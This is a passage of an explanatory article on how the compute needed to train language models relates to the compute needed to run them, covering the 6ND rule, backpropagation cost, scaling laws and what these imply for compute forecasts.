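# How the hardware needed to train an AI model relates to the hardware needed to run it, and what this means for compute forecasts

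## What are training compute and running compute?

Training compute is the arithmetic done to produce an AI model. Running compute, which many papers call inference compute, is the arithmetic done to use it. Both can be measured in the same unit because both consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers on the same kind of chip. The two amounts are also related, because training a model mostly consists of running it a huge number of times on material for which the right answer is already available, and correcting it along the way. An estimate of the compute needed to run a model is therefore also part of an estimate of the compute needed to train it.

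### Running a model and training it

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Beam, described in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 501.3 billion parameters. Only 23.4 billion of them, called the active parameters, are used to process any given piece of text, because most of Beam's layers hold 256 alternative blocks of parameters and a small routing network picks eight. Only the active parameters matter for counting arithmetic, since the chips do no work on the rest.

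A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, fragments that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Beam's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens. In a forward pass, the software turns the text so far into numbers, passes them through the model's layers (Beam has 52) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, it picks one of the likely tokens, appends it, and runs another forward pass on the longer text. A 500-token answer takes about 500 forward passes, one after another, in addition to the computation needed to process the question.

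Training uses existing text, so the model's prediction at every position can be compared with the true next token. After the forward pass, a backward pass starts from the size of the error and goes through the layers in reverse, calculating for each parameter how much the error would change if that parameter were slightly larger. Gradient descent then shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

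A model with a single parameter can illustrate a training step. Suppose the model multiplies its input by w, w is currently 2, and the right answer for the input 3 is 9. The forward pass gives 6. If we measure error as the squared difference, (3w − 9)², the error is 9. Its slope with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.01, w becomes 2 + 0.01 × 18 = 2.18, and the next forward pass gives 6.54, which is closer to 9. Real training repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times.

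Developers also average the slopes over a large batch of examples before each update, because the slope from one example is a poor guide to all the others. Beam's first 3,547 updates used 178.53 billion tokens, or about 50 million per update. At that batch size, the whole run of 23.8 trillion tokens would take about 473,000 updates. Every token went through a forward and a backward pass. The update happens only once per batch and adds very little arithmetic. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and using the model requires only forward passes.

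### An amount of work and a rate of work

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a rate, much as litres per second measures the flow of water. FLOP/s is therefore the unit for the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. It can also describe a brain, though that estimate involves much more guesswork.

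The usual abbreviations make it easy to confuse amounts of computation with rates. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a smaller language model, uses "TFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second and, in the same paragraph, "TFLOPs" for trillions of operations. The model's main training stage took 235,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, with each chip averaging 65.52 trillion FLOP/s. The total is therefore 235,000 × 3,600 seconds × 6.552 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Some papers, such as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), use petaflop-days instead. Despite its name, a petaflop-day is an amount, equal to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustained for 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

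An A100 can in principle do far more than 65.52 trillion FLOP/s. Its peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s when each number occupies 16 bits, and half that in a 32-bit mode, according to the Nvidia data sheet cited in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026). The share of the peak that a training run achieves in useful arithmetic is its utilisation (model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU). At 65.52 trillion FLOP/s, utilisation is 21% of the 16-bit peak. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the usual range for language models at 20 to 60%. Utilisation is below 100% because the chips lose time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory, and some calculations can't begin until others have finished. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43% on Nvidia's H100 chips, a range that *Benchmarking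 Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses as a realistic basis for estimates.

So the total for a training run is the number of chips, times the peak FLOP/s of each, times the seconds, times the utilisation. For Beam's first and main stage of learning from text (pretraining), the figures from Reflection work out as follows:

- 6,144 chips with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each make a cluster with a peak of 1.38 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
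- The run lasted 21.9 days, or 1.89 million seconds. At full speed throughout, the cluster would have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Average utilisation was 18%, which brings the total down to 4.7 × 10²⁴.
- Only 77% of the time went into steps that survived into the final model, which leaves 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The last correction covers crashes, the work the cluster had to repeat after them (the run recovered from 103 interruptions), and 1.7 days when Reflection used the machines for something else.

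The total can also be estimated without knowing the hardware. Erben and colleagues give a rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per training token, which for Beam yields 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within about 10% of the first answer. Reflection used the same rule to calculate its utilisation figure, so the agreement is better evidence that the counts of chips, days and tokens are consistent than that the rule is accurate. Still, a 10% difference is small by the standards of the field; the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

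Leaving out utilisation and lost time does much more damage. Chips times peak speed times days gives a figure about seven times too high for Beam's pretraining. It would also put that stage alone above 10²⁵ FLOP, the line past which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and imposes extra duties on its developer. (Pretraining was not the whole of Beam's training. Reflection followed it with about four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, on roughly 10,500 chips of the same type.)

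The dollar cost of a given amount of compute also depends on chip utilisation and rental prices. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars by dividing by the FLOP one chip delivers in an hour and multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. For Nvidia's H800, they assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% in pretraining and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. 10²⁴ FLOP therefore costs about $1.2 million at the highest utilisation and lowest rent, and about $5.6 million, nearly five times as much, at the lowest utilisation and highest rent.

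### Does training or running cost more?

People give opposite answers about how training compute compares with running compute, often because they mean different things by running compute. It can mean the compute for one token, which is one forward pass, or the compute for one task, which is the compute per token times the number of tokens in the task. It can also mean the compute for everything the model does for all its users until its developer retires it.

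*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) illustrates how much training compute and running compute differ, using a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It assumes that the developer trains the model on 3.5 trillion tokens, the amount that makes the best use of the training compute. A forward and a backward pass together take about three times as much compute as a forward pass alone, so training takes as much compute as 10.5 trillion forward passes. The paper also assumes that 300 million people each send the model one query a day, and that each query uses 1,000 tokens.

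| What "running" refers to | Forward passes | Cost of training, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | about 10 trillion times as much |
| One query of 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | about 10 billion times as much |
| A year of queries from 300 million people | 110 trillion | about one tenth as much |

At that level of use, the total compute for running the model overtakes the total for training it after 35 days. The model is the same in every row, so a report that running takes trivial compute next to training and a report that it takes most of the compute may both be correct for the same system.

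Only the compute per token is more or less a technical property of the model. The compute per task also depends on how long the model works. The same model uses a hundred times as much compute when it reasons for 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000. Lifetime running compute depends on the number of users as well. In the example above, with 300,000 daily users instead of 300 million, a year of running would take about 1% of the training compute. The per-token figure is the one to start from when working out how training and running compute relate in general, because it doesn't depend on the number of users.

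"Training" is ambiguous too, and this ambiguity can reverse the answer in the other direction. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the field, estimates from press reports that in 2025 the developer Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. But Epoch AI takes the $4.1 billion to be all of Anthropic's research and development compute, which at a typical developer includes experiments, the generation of artificial training data, and models that are never released. Denain and Wu were able to separate out the final training runs, the ones that produced released models, at three companies. Those runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If Anthropic's share was in that range, its final runs cost between $0.4 billion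 and $0.9 billion, and running its models cost at least about three times as much. This assumes Anthropic is similar to those companies, since nobody outside Anthropic seems to know its actual share.

Training compute in the narrower sense, the FLOP used in the final run, is the natural figure to compare with running compute per token, because both describe a single model. The broader sense describes a company's compute budget for a year.

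### One question from two ends

The link between training compute and running compute matters mostly for systems that don't exist yet. It raises two related questions. One is how much hardware it takes to train a system, given the amount needed to run it. The other is how many copies of a system an organisation can run if it has enough hardware to train it.

The first form suits a forecaster who has some idea of the running compute, perhaps from a comparison with the human brain, but no direct evidence about training compute. She needs to know the training compute because somebody must pay for the entire training run before anyone can run even one copy, whereas running can begin on a few machines and grow along with revenue. Training compute therefore largely determines who can build the system and when. Erben and colleagues also point out that developers can estimate training compute before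 they begin, and that it tracks the money they need.

Training compute also sets a minimum cluster size, because training runs don't last indefinitely. Erben and colleagues put the usual length for leading models at two to four months and think it unlikely that any run will exceed a year. If a system takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, finishing in 100 days requires a cluster that sustains 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation the developer needs about 290,000 of them, all working on one job. A developer with a tenth as many chips would need almost three years, and in practice would have to wait for better chips or better methods.

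The second form of the question is what the cluster's owner can do with it after training, which depends on how much computation the trained model needs to run. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of advanced AI involves both forms, because it estimates when a model could be trained but defines that model by the effect of running it. As Epoch AI summarises it, Cotra asked in which year some project could attain the computation to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose many copies, once running, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

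The first developer to build a model has to pay for experiments as well as the final training run. By Denain and Wu's figures, total research spending is about four to ten times larger than spending on the final run, so a forecast that counts only the final run would give too early a date for the first developer. That forecast may be about right for a follower who already knows which methods work, but Denain and Wu's evidence for this is thin. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its spending to final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company catching up, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

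## Why does training require running the model so many times?

Training a language model on D tokens takes about 3D times as much compute as running it on one token. The factor of 3 comes from the arithmetic of a single training step and is the same for small and large models. D is in the trillions for current models because of how today's neural networks learn, but it isn't mathematically necessary for D to be that large.

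### Six operations per parameter per token

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. Each layer receives a list of numbers and outputs weighted sums of them, with the parameters as the weights. For each token, each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition to a running total, so a forward pass through a model with N active parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

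The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it has to find two slopes where the forward pass found one product. Take a model with two layers of one parameter each. The first layer multiplies its input by w = 2, and the second multiplies the result by v = 0.5. For the input 3, the first layer gives 6 and the second gives 3. If the right answer is 4, the squared error is 1, and its slope with respect to the output is 2 × (3 − 4) = −2. At the second layer, the backward pass does two multiplications with this −2:

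- −2 × 6 = −12 is the slope with respect to v, which gradient descent needs in order to adjust v.
- −2 × 0.5 = −1 is the slope with respect to the number that came from the first layer. Gradient descent doesn't adjust that number, but without this slope there is no way to work out the slope for w, which is −1 × 3 = −3.

In a large model nearly every parameter goes through the same two multiplications on the way back, and each product again goes into a sum. That makes 4N FLOP per token, and 6N with the forward pass included, which is the rule of thumb already applied to Beam. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this count for their experiments at OpenAI, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it. For a whole training run of D tokens:

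- training compute: C = 6ND
- running compute per token: 2N
- training compute divided by running compute per token: 6ND / 2N = 3D

Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token, and running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Training therefore takes about as much compute as running the model on three times the number of training tokens, regardless of how many parameters it has. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.4 × 10¹² = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and running it takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Chinchilla would have to read or write about 4.2 trillion tokens before its running compute matched its training compute.

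| Model | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (6ND) | Running compute per token (2N) | Ratio (3D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.9 trillion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 0.9 trillion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 trillion |
| Beam (pretraining) | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10¹⁰ | 71 trillion |

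Gopher (an earlier DeepMind model) is 1.6 times the size of GPT-3 but has the same ratio, because both models were trained on the same number of tokens (D). Developers who follow Chinchilla's example train larger models on more tokens, so the ratio can still rise with size, but only because D rises. The formula also assumes that the model learns from existing text, so reinforcement learning needs a different count.

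Hoffmann and colleagues compared 6ND with an itemised count of every major operation, for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The itemised count was between 1% lower and 10% higher than 6ND. This checks only the estimate for the forward pass, since both counts assume that the backward pass takes exactly twice as much compute.

The main computation 6ND leaves out is attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it increases the computation in the forward pass by a fraction equal to the number of earlier tokens divided by 12 times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that passes between layers). For a width of 1,600 and 1,024 earlier tokens, the increase is 5%. For a width of 8,192, attention takes as much computation as all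 the parameters together once there are about 98,000 earlier tokens. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) dropped 6ND for this reason in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) keeps 6ND as the estimate of training compute, on the grounds that most training uses short texts. That seems a fair reason to use 6ND for training, but it doesn't apply to running the model. If a model trains on short texts and then processes a 98,000-token document, each token near the end takes 4N FLOP instead of 2N, so training takes about 1.5D times as much compute as processing one of those tokens.

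### Why the backward pass can't cost much more

A training step takes far less compute than the most obvious method would, which is to nudge each parameter in turn, run the model again, and see how the error changes. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, so this method would have taken 70 billion extra forward passes for each token, and about 23 billion times as much compute as its training used. The results would also have been inexact. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains that a small nudge makes rounding errors worse, while a large one makes the estimated slope less accurate.

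The backward pass avoids all this by going through the calculation once in reverse and reusing the slopes it has already found. The general result is called the cheap gradient principle. Computing the gradient, which is the full list of slopes, one for each parameter, takes at most a small constant times as much computation as the function itself, however many parameters there are. Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved that computing a function and all its slopes together takes at most three times as many operations as computing the function alone, not counting additions and multiplications by constants. If those are counted too, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a bound of five times for polynomials. Griewank (1989), in *On Automatic Differentiation*, also arrived at five.

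The factor of five comes from multiplication. Suppose one step multiplies a by b. On the way back, the slope for a is the slope of the product times b, and the slope for b is the slope of the product times a. Each result is added to a running total, because a and b may also appear elsewhere in the calculation. These two multiplications and two additions, plus the original multiplication, make five operations. An addition becomes three operations, because its slope passes back unchanged and only the two running totals need updating. A mixture of multiplications and additions therefore can't exceed five operations for each original one. For neural networks, the factor is three because half of their operations are additions inside a weighted sum. Each partial total in such a sum feeds into only one later step, so these additions need no arithmetic on the way back.

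The principle applies to functions that output a single number, as the error in training does, and it assumes that computing the derivative of each elementary step takes about as much computation as the step itself. Neural networks meet both conditions. The early results also assumed smooth functions, but many networks contain units that output zero for every negative input and so have a sharp corner at zero. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) extended the principle to functions with such corners, again with a constant that doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

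The bound covers arithmetic but not memory. In the two-layer example, the backward pass needed the first layer's output, 6, so that value had to stay in memory until then. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) points out that a developer can instead recalculate such values when the backward pass reaches them. Recalculating all of them would require a second forward pass, so a training step would take 8N operations per token instead of 6N.

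### Why one token teaches so little

The cheap gradient principle puts a ceiling on the cost of one training step. The number of steps is a separate matter, and here the evidence comes mostly from experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula to their final error L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

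The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable text is even for a perfect model. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from training on too few tokens. The third term is 1.24 after a billion tokens, 0.25 after GPT-3's 300 billion, and 0.16 after Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. Because the exponent is only 0.28, halving this term takes about 12 times as many tokens, which is the most direct explanation of why D is so large.

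Noise is one reason progress is so slow. The slopes from a single sentence reflect both regularities of language and accidents of that sentence. A report of a football match in Leeds pushes the parameters towards predicting "Leeds" in places where some other town would do just as well. These accidents cancel over many examples, but slowly. Averaging 100 independent examples reduces the noise only tenfold. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a classical result that methods of this type can't in general do better than an exponent of 0.5. At 0.5, halving the third term would take four times as many tokens. The measured exponent is 0.28, well below 0.5, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

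Learning theory offers another argument, which links the number of examples to the number of adjustable quantities. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a simple version for models that answer yes or no. Suppose training picks one model out of M possible ones. To be confident, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, that every one of them has an error rate on new cases within ε of its error rate on the training examples, it is enough to have

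(ln 2M + ln 1/δ) / 2ε²

independent examples. The proof is short. For any single model, the chance of a misleading sample shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Adding up these chances over all M models gives a total that stays below δ once the sample is large enough.

The logarithm of M is where the parameters come in. If each of N parameters takes up 16 bits, there are 2^(16N) possible models, and ln M is about 11N. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 555 examples per parameter. A model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters would need 39 trillion examples, 28 times as many as the tokens Chinchilla processed. (This is only a rough comparison, since tokens in a text aren't independent and predicting one isn't a yes-or-no question.)

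The bound is loose because it covers every model that the parameters could describe, including absurd ones that training would never reach. Real networks often have far more parameters than training examples and still do well on new cases, even though they have the capacity to memorise. Zhao describes experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which deep networks fitted randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. The same kind of network can therefore memorise nonsense and generalise from real data, and a bound that depends only on network size is the same in both cases.

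Language models even seem to go against the bound's general pattern, in which a larger model needs more examples. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given error. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues likewise implies that a model four times as large as Chinchilla would match its error after about 750 billion tokens, roughly half as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

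More fundamentally, the bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but the question here is how many are necessary. Learning theory also has results on the necessary number, but they are about the worst case. If the right answers could be arbitrary, seeing some of them would reveal nothing about the rest, and a learner would have to see nearly all of them. Text is far from this worst case, because seeing some of the right answers reveals a lot about the others.

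### Batches save time but don't save passes

If a forward and a backward pass took a thousandth of a second per token, processing Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens one after another would take about 750 years. Pretraining took three weeks because thousands of chips shared each batch of about 50 million tokens. The updates still have to happen in sequence, because each one starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

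Larger batches mean fewer updates, but only up to a point. Once the average of the slopes is accurate, more examples make it only slightly more accurate. Kaplan and colleagues describe the trade-off with an equation from earlier work. Let S be the number of updates a model needs to reach a given error, and E the number of tokens it processes on the way. Then

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

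where S_min is the smallest possible number of updates and E_min the smallest possible number of tokens. E_min divided by S_min is the critical batch size. For illustration, suppose S_min is 100,000 updates and E_min is 1 trillion tokens, which makes the critical batch size 10 million tokens:

| Batch size | Updates | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.1 million | 1.1 trillion |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 2 trillion |
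| 100 million | 110,000 | 11 trillion |

Increasing the batch size from 1 million to 10 million tokens cuts the number of updates by more than 80% and nearly doubles the compute. Another tenfold increase cuts the updates by less than half and multiplies the compute by more than five. Training needs at least E_min tokens at any batch size. More chips can therefore shorten a training run, but they can't reduce the number of passes, and using them to raise the batch size past the critical point increases the number of passes.

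The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because the patterns it has yet to learn are fainter and take more averaging to detect. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, it doubled with every 13% fall in error and reached 1 to 2 million tokens for the largest models they could train in 2020. Beam's batches were at least 25 times larger than that. Some of the difference is expected for a better model, but Reflection may also have used some extra compute to finish sooner, and the batch size alone doesn't show whether it did.

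### Could a better learner manage with fewer passes?

The ratio 3D is arithmetic and holds for any network of this type trained with backward passes. The size of D is an empirical matter, and nothing above proves that it has to be in the trillions. The constants 410.7 and 0.28 describe one family of models, one collection of text and one training method, and Hoffmann and colleagues urge researchers to find methods with larger exponents. People become fluent after hearing and reading far fewer words than any of these models was trained on, so learning language can't itself require large amounts of text.

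A more sample-efficient training method, which learns as much from fewer examples, would lower the ratio in proportion to the number of examples. If a developer could match Chinchilla with the same number of parameters and a tenth of the tokens, training would take 5.9 × 10²² FLOP, running the model would take as much compute as it does now, and the ratio would fall from 4.2 trillion to 420 billion. A forecaster who estimates training compute from running compute using today's values of D assumes that no such method will be found.

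Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six every year. But compute can fall because each pass takes less of it, with no change in the number of passes. Beck and colleagues, for example, trained 672 models of up to 7 billion parameters to compare the standard design with xLSTM, which has no attention and whose compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. For the same training compute, xLSTM models had a lower error. Yet at each level of compute, the best models of both designs had processed about the same number of tokens. The xLSTM models did better because a pass through a model of a given size took less compute, which left room for more parameters.

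Reusing text does not lower D, which counts every token a model processes, including repeats. Six passes over the same text therefore take as much compute as one pass over six times as much text. Reuse does reduce the amount of text needed, which matters because good text is limited. Kaplan and colleagues normally trained each model on 131 billion tokens, drawn from a collection of about 22 billion, so the models processed most of the text about six times. Models with fewer than a billion parameters showed little sign of memorising it, but when the researchers cut the collection by a factor of about 1,000, memorisation set in very early. Hoffmann and colleagues reused text more sparingly (Chinchilla was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over and on most other sources less than once), and they caution that their conclusions may not hold for models that go through their data more than once.

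D has risen from 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 to 23.8 trillion for Beam, a factor of about 80 in six years. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers deliberately train small models on more tokens than would be best for a given training budget, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The increase therefore doesn't mean that models need 80 times as much text to learn well. Beam uses less than a seventh as many parameters per token as GPT-3, and much of its extra training went into making that possible.

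## How does the cost of training grow with the cost of running?

Training a model on D tokens takes about 3D times as much compute as running it on one token, so how training compute grows with running compute depends on whether developers increase D as models get larger. If they keep D fixed, a model that takes ten times as much compute to run takes ten times as much to train. If they raise D in proportion to the number of parameters, it takes a hundred times as much to train. Experiments since 2022 mostly support raising parameters and tokens at about the same rate, which makes running compute per token grow roughly as the square root of training compute.

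### How researchers find the best split

With a training budget of 10²¹ FLOP, a developer can train a model with 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens or one with 10 billion parameters on 17 billion tokens, because 6ND is about 10²¹ in both cases. The small model lacks the capacity to learn everything in that much text, and the large one is trained on too little text to use its capacity. The error is lowest at a size between these two. In scaling-law experiments, researchers find the best size for several small budgets and work out how it changes as the budget grows.

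Hoffmann and colleagues measured most directly how the best model size grows with the training budget, using nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, on as many tokens as the budget allowed. They then fitted a parabola to error against model size and took its lowest point as the best size. Plotting the nine best sizes against budget on logarithmic axes, they fitted a straight line, which corresponds to a power law, N ∝ C^a, where N is the best model size and C is the budget. The slope of the line gives the exponent a, which they found to be 0.49.

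Running a model takes 2N floating-point operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. If N grows as C^a, where C is training compute, then running compute per token also grows as C^a, and the number of training tokens, D, grows as C^(1−a). If a is 0.5, parameters and training tokens should grow equally fast.

Two other methods gave similar exponents. In the first, the researchers trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and found the run with the lowest error at each of 1,500 levels of compute. This gave an exponent of 0.50. In the second, they calculated the best split from their formula for the error, which has exponents of 0.34 for N and 0.28 for D. At the best split, a 1% increase in N lowers the error by as much as a 1% increase in D, so a = 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28). This is 0.45 with these rounded exponents, and the paper reports 0.46.

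### Why the 2020 and 2022 answers differed

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best number of parameters grows as training compute to the power of 0.73. By their law, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many training tokens. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues link this result to the practice, common until 2022, of building ever larger models while keeping the training text at about 300 billion tokens.

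They also tested the two laws against each other. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the 2020 law recommends about 4.7 billion parameters and the 2022 law about 2.9 billion. The researchers trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower error. Chinchilla was the same test at a much larger scale. With a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about the same training compute, it got 67.6% on a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. (Some of the gain may have come from a better method of updating the parameters, which the researchers introduced at the same time.)

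Their main explanation for the disagreement is the learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent. Developers shrink the steps towards the end of a run, because large steps make quick progress early on but keep overshooting later. Kaplan and colleagues normally planned their runs for 131 billion tokens and fitted their law to the error at all stages of the run. But 10 billion tokens into such a run the steps are still large, so the model's error is higher than if the run had been planned to end there. This made short runs look worse than they were, which matters most for small budgets, where short runs on larger models would have been the best choice. The best sizes at small budgets therefore came out too low, and the line through all the points too steep. Kaplan and colleagues had compared different schedules and found that the choice hardly mattered, but only among schedules that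 ended with very small steps, so the finding doesn't cover errors measured in the middle of a run.

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) cites two later explanations for the gap. Pearce and Song trace it to how the two groups counted parameters, while Porian and colleagues trace it to the compute of the last layer and to details of tuning. Kaplan and colleagues left the table that converts tokens into numbers out of their parameter counts. In one of their smallest models, with two layers and a width of 128, that table has 6.4 million parameters and everything else has 0.4 million. In their largest model, the table adds only about 5%. Leaving it out shrinks the count for small models by a much larger share than for large ones, so model size appears to grow faster with compute than it does.

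Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail eventually. Under it, training text grows so slowly with the compute budget that the predicted error eventually drops below what they thought possible with that much text. They estimated that this would happen at around 10⁴ petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. The training compute for Gopher and Chinchilla was within that range.

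### The square-root relation

In Hoffmann and colleagues' projections from their training curves, the best number of tokens per parameter stays close to 20, from 20.0 for a model with 400 million parameters to 21.6 for one with 10 trillion. Substituting D = 20N into the formula for training compute gives

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

so N = √(C/120). Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, uses the same formula in a software tool for planning AI hardware. If F is the running compute per token, then F = 2N and C = 30F².

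| Training compute (C) | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Running compute per token (2N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 9.1 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP |

When training compute grows tenfold, running compute per token grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Under the 2020 law, the factor is 10^0.73, or about 5.4. The gap widens with larger increases. From the top row to the bottom one, training compute rises 10,000-fold and running compute per token rises 100-fold, whereas the 2020 exponent would give a rise of about 830-fold.

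Errors grow when a forecaster estimates training compute from running compute. A forecaster who overestimates running compute by a factor of 10 will overestimate training compute by a factor of 100 under the 20-to-1 rule, and by a factor of about 23 under the 2020 law.

The last row is also far outside the range that was tested. Its budget is more than three million times the largest of the nine for which Hoffmann and colleagues found the model size with the lowest loss, and 17,000 times Chinchilla's. They had only two large models to compare, Chinchilla and Gopher, and tested nothing between those and the small runs.

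Models that developers have built also provide some evidence. Villalobos and Atkinson plotted training compute against the compute for a single inference for language models published since 2012, and found that one inference usually took close to the square root of the training compute, though with a lot of variation. Many of these models are older than Chinchilla, so their developers can't have been following its rule.

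If an inference means one forward pass for one token, running compute divided by the square root of training compute is 2N / √(6ND), or about 0.82 / √(D/N). This ratio therefore varies only with D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter.

| Model | Training tokens per active parameter | Running compute per token ÷ √(training compute) |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.1 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 0.62 |
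| Chinchilla | 20 | 0.18 |
| Beam (pretraining) | 1,017 | 0.026 |

The older models are close to the square root because they had one or two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla is about five times below the square root, and Beam about 40 times below. The older values are near 1 partly by a coincidence of units, since counting compute in trillions of FLOP would change every number in the last column by a factor of a million. The exponent of one half doesn't depend on the units, and it is the more interesting part of the finding.

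Even the exponent depends on developers' choices. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and was trained on 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3. It took about 2.7 times as much compute to train as GPT-3 and 3 times as much per token to run. A square-root relation would have predicted only 1.7 times as much running compute. If developers had kept training on about 300 billion tokens, running compute would have continued to grow in proportion to training compute.

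Developers also have considerable freedom to choose a model's size at any given budget, because error rises only slowly as the size moves away from the best one. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size can reach the same error with at most 20% more compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that the 20-to-1 rule also leaves out running costs.

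The rule of 20 tokens per parameter came from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Beam, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter but only 47 per total parameter. Experiments on dense models can't show which of these ratios to compare with 20.

### What newer fits change

The formula gives the weakest of Hoffmann and colleagues' three results. For a model with 67 billion parameters, it implies 4.1 trillion training tokens, or 61 per parameter, while the other two methods give 1.5 and 1.7 trillion. For 10 trillion parameters, it implies 143 tokens per parameter. Yet the paper gives an uncertainty range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent from the formula, compared with 0.462 to 0.534 for the one from the valleys.

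In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data and re-examined the fit, including these ranges. Videau and colleagues report that this replication reaffirmed the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. When they fitted a formula of the same form to 245 of the original measurements, they got 1.91 instead of 1.69 for the error that remains even for a perfect model. The individual constants in the 2022 formula are therefore less reliable than the 20-to-1 rule.

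Videau and colleagues, who work at Meta, think the formula itself needs changing. It adds up one term for model size and one for training text, which implies that extra text lowers the error by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

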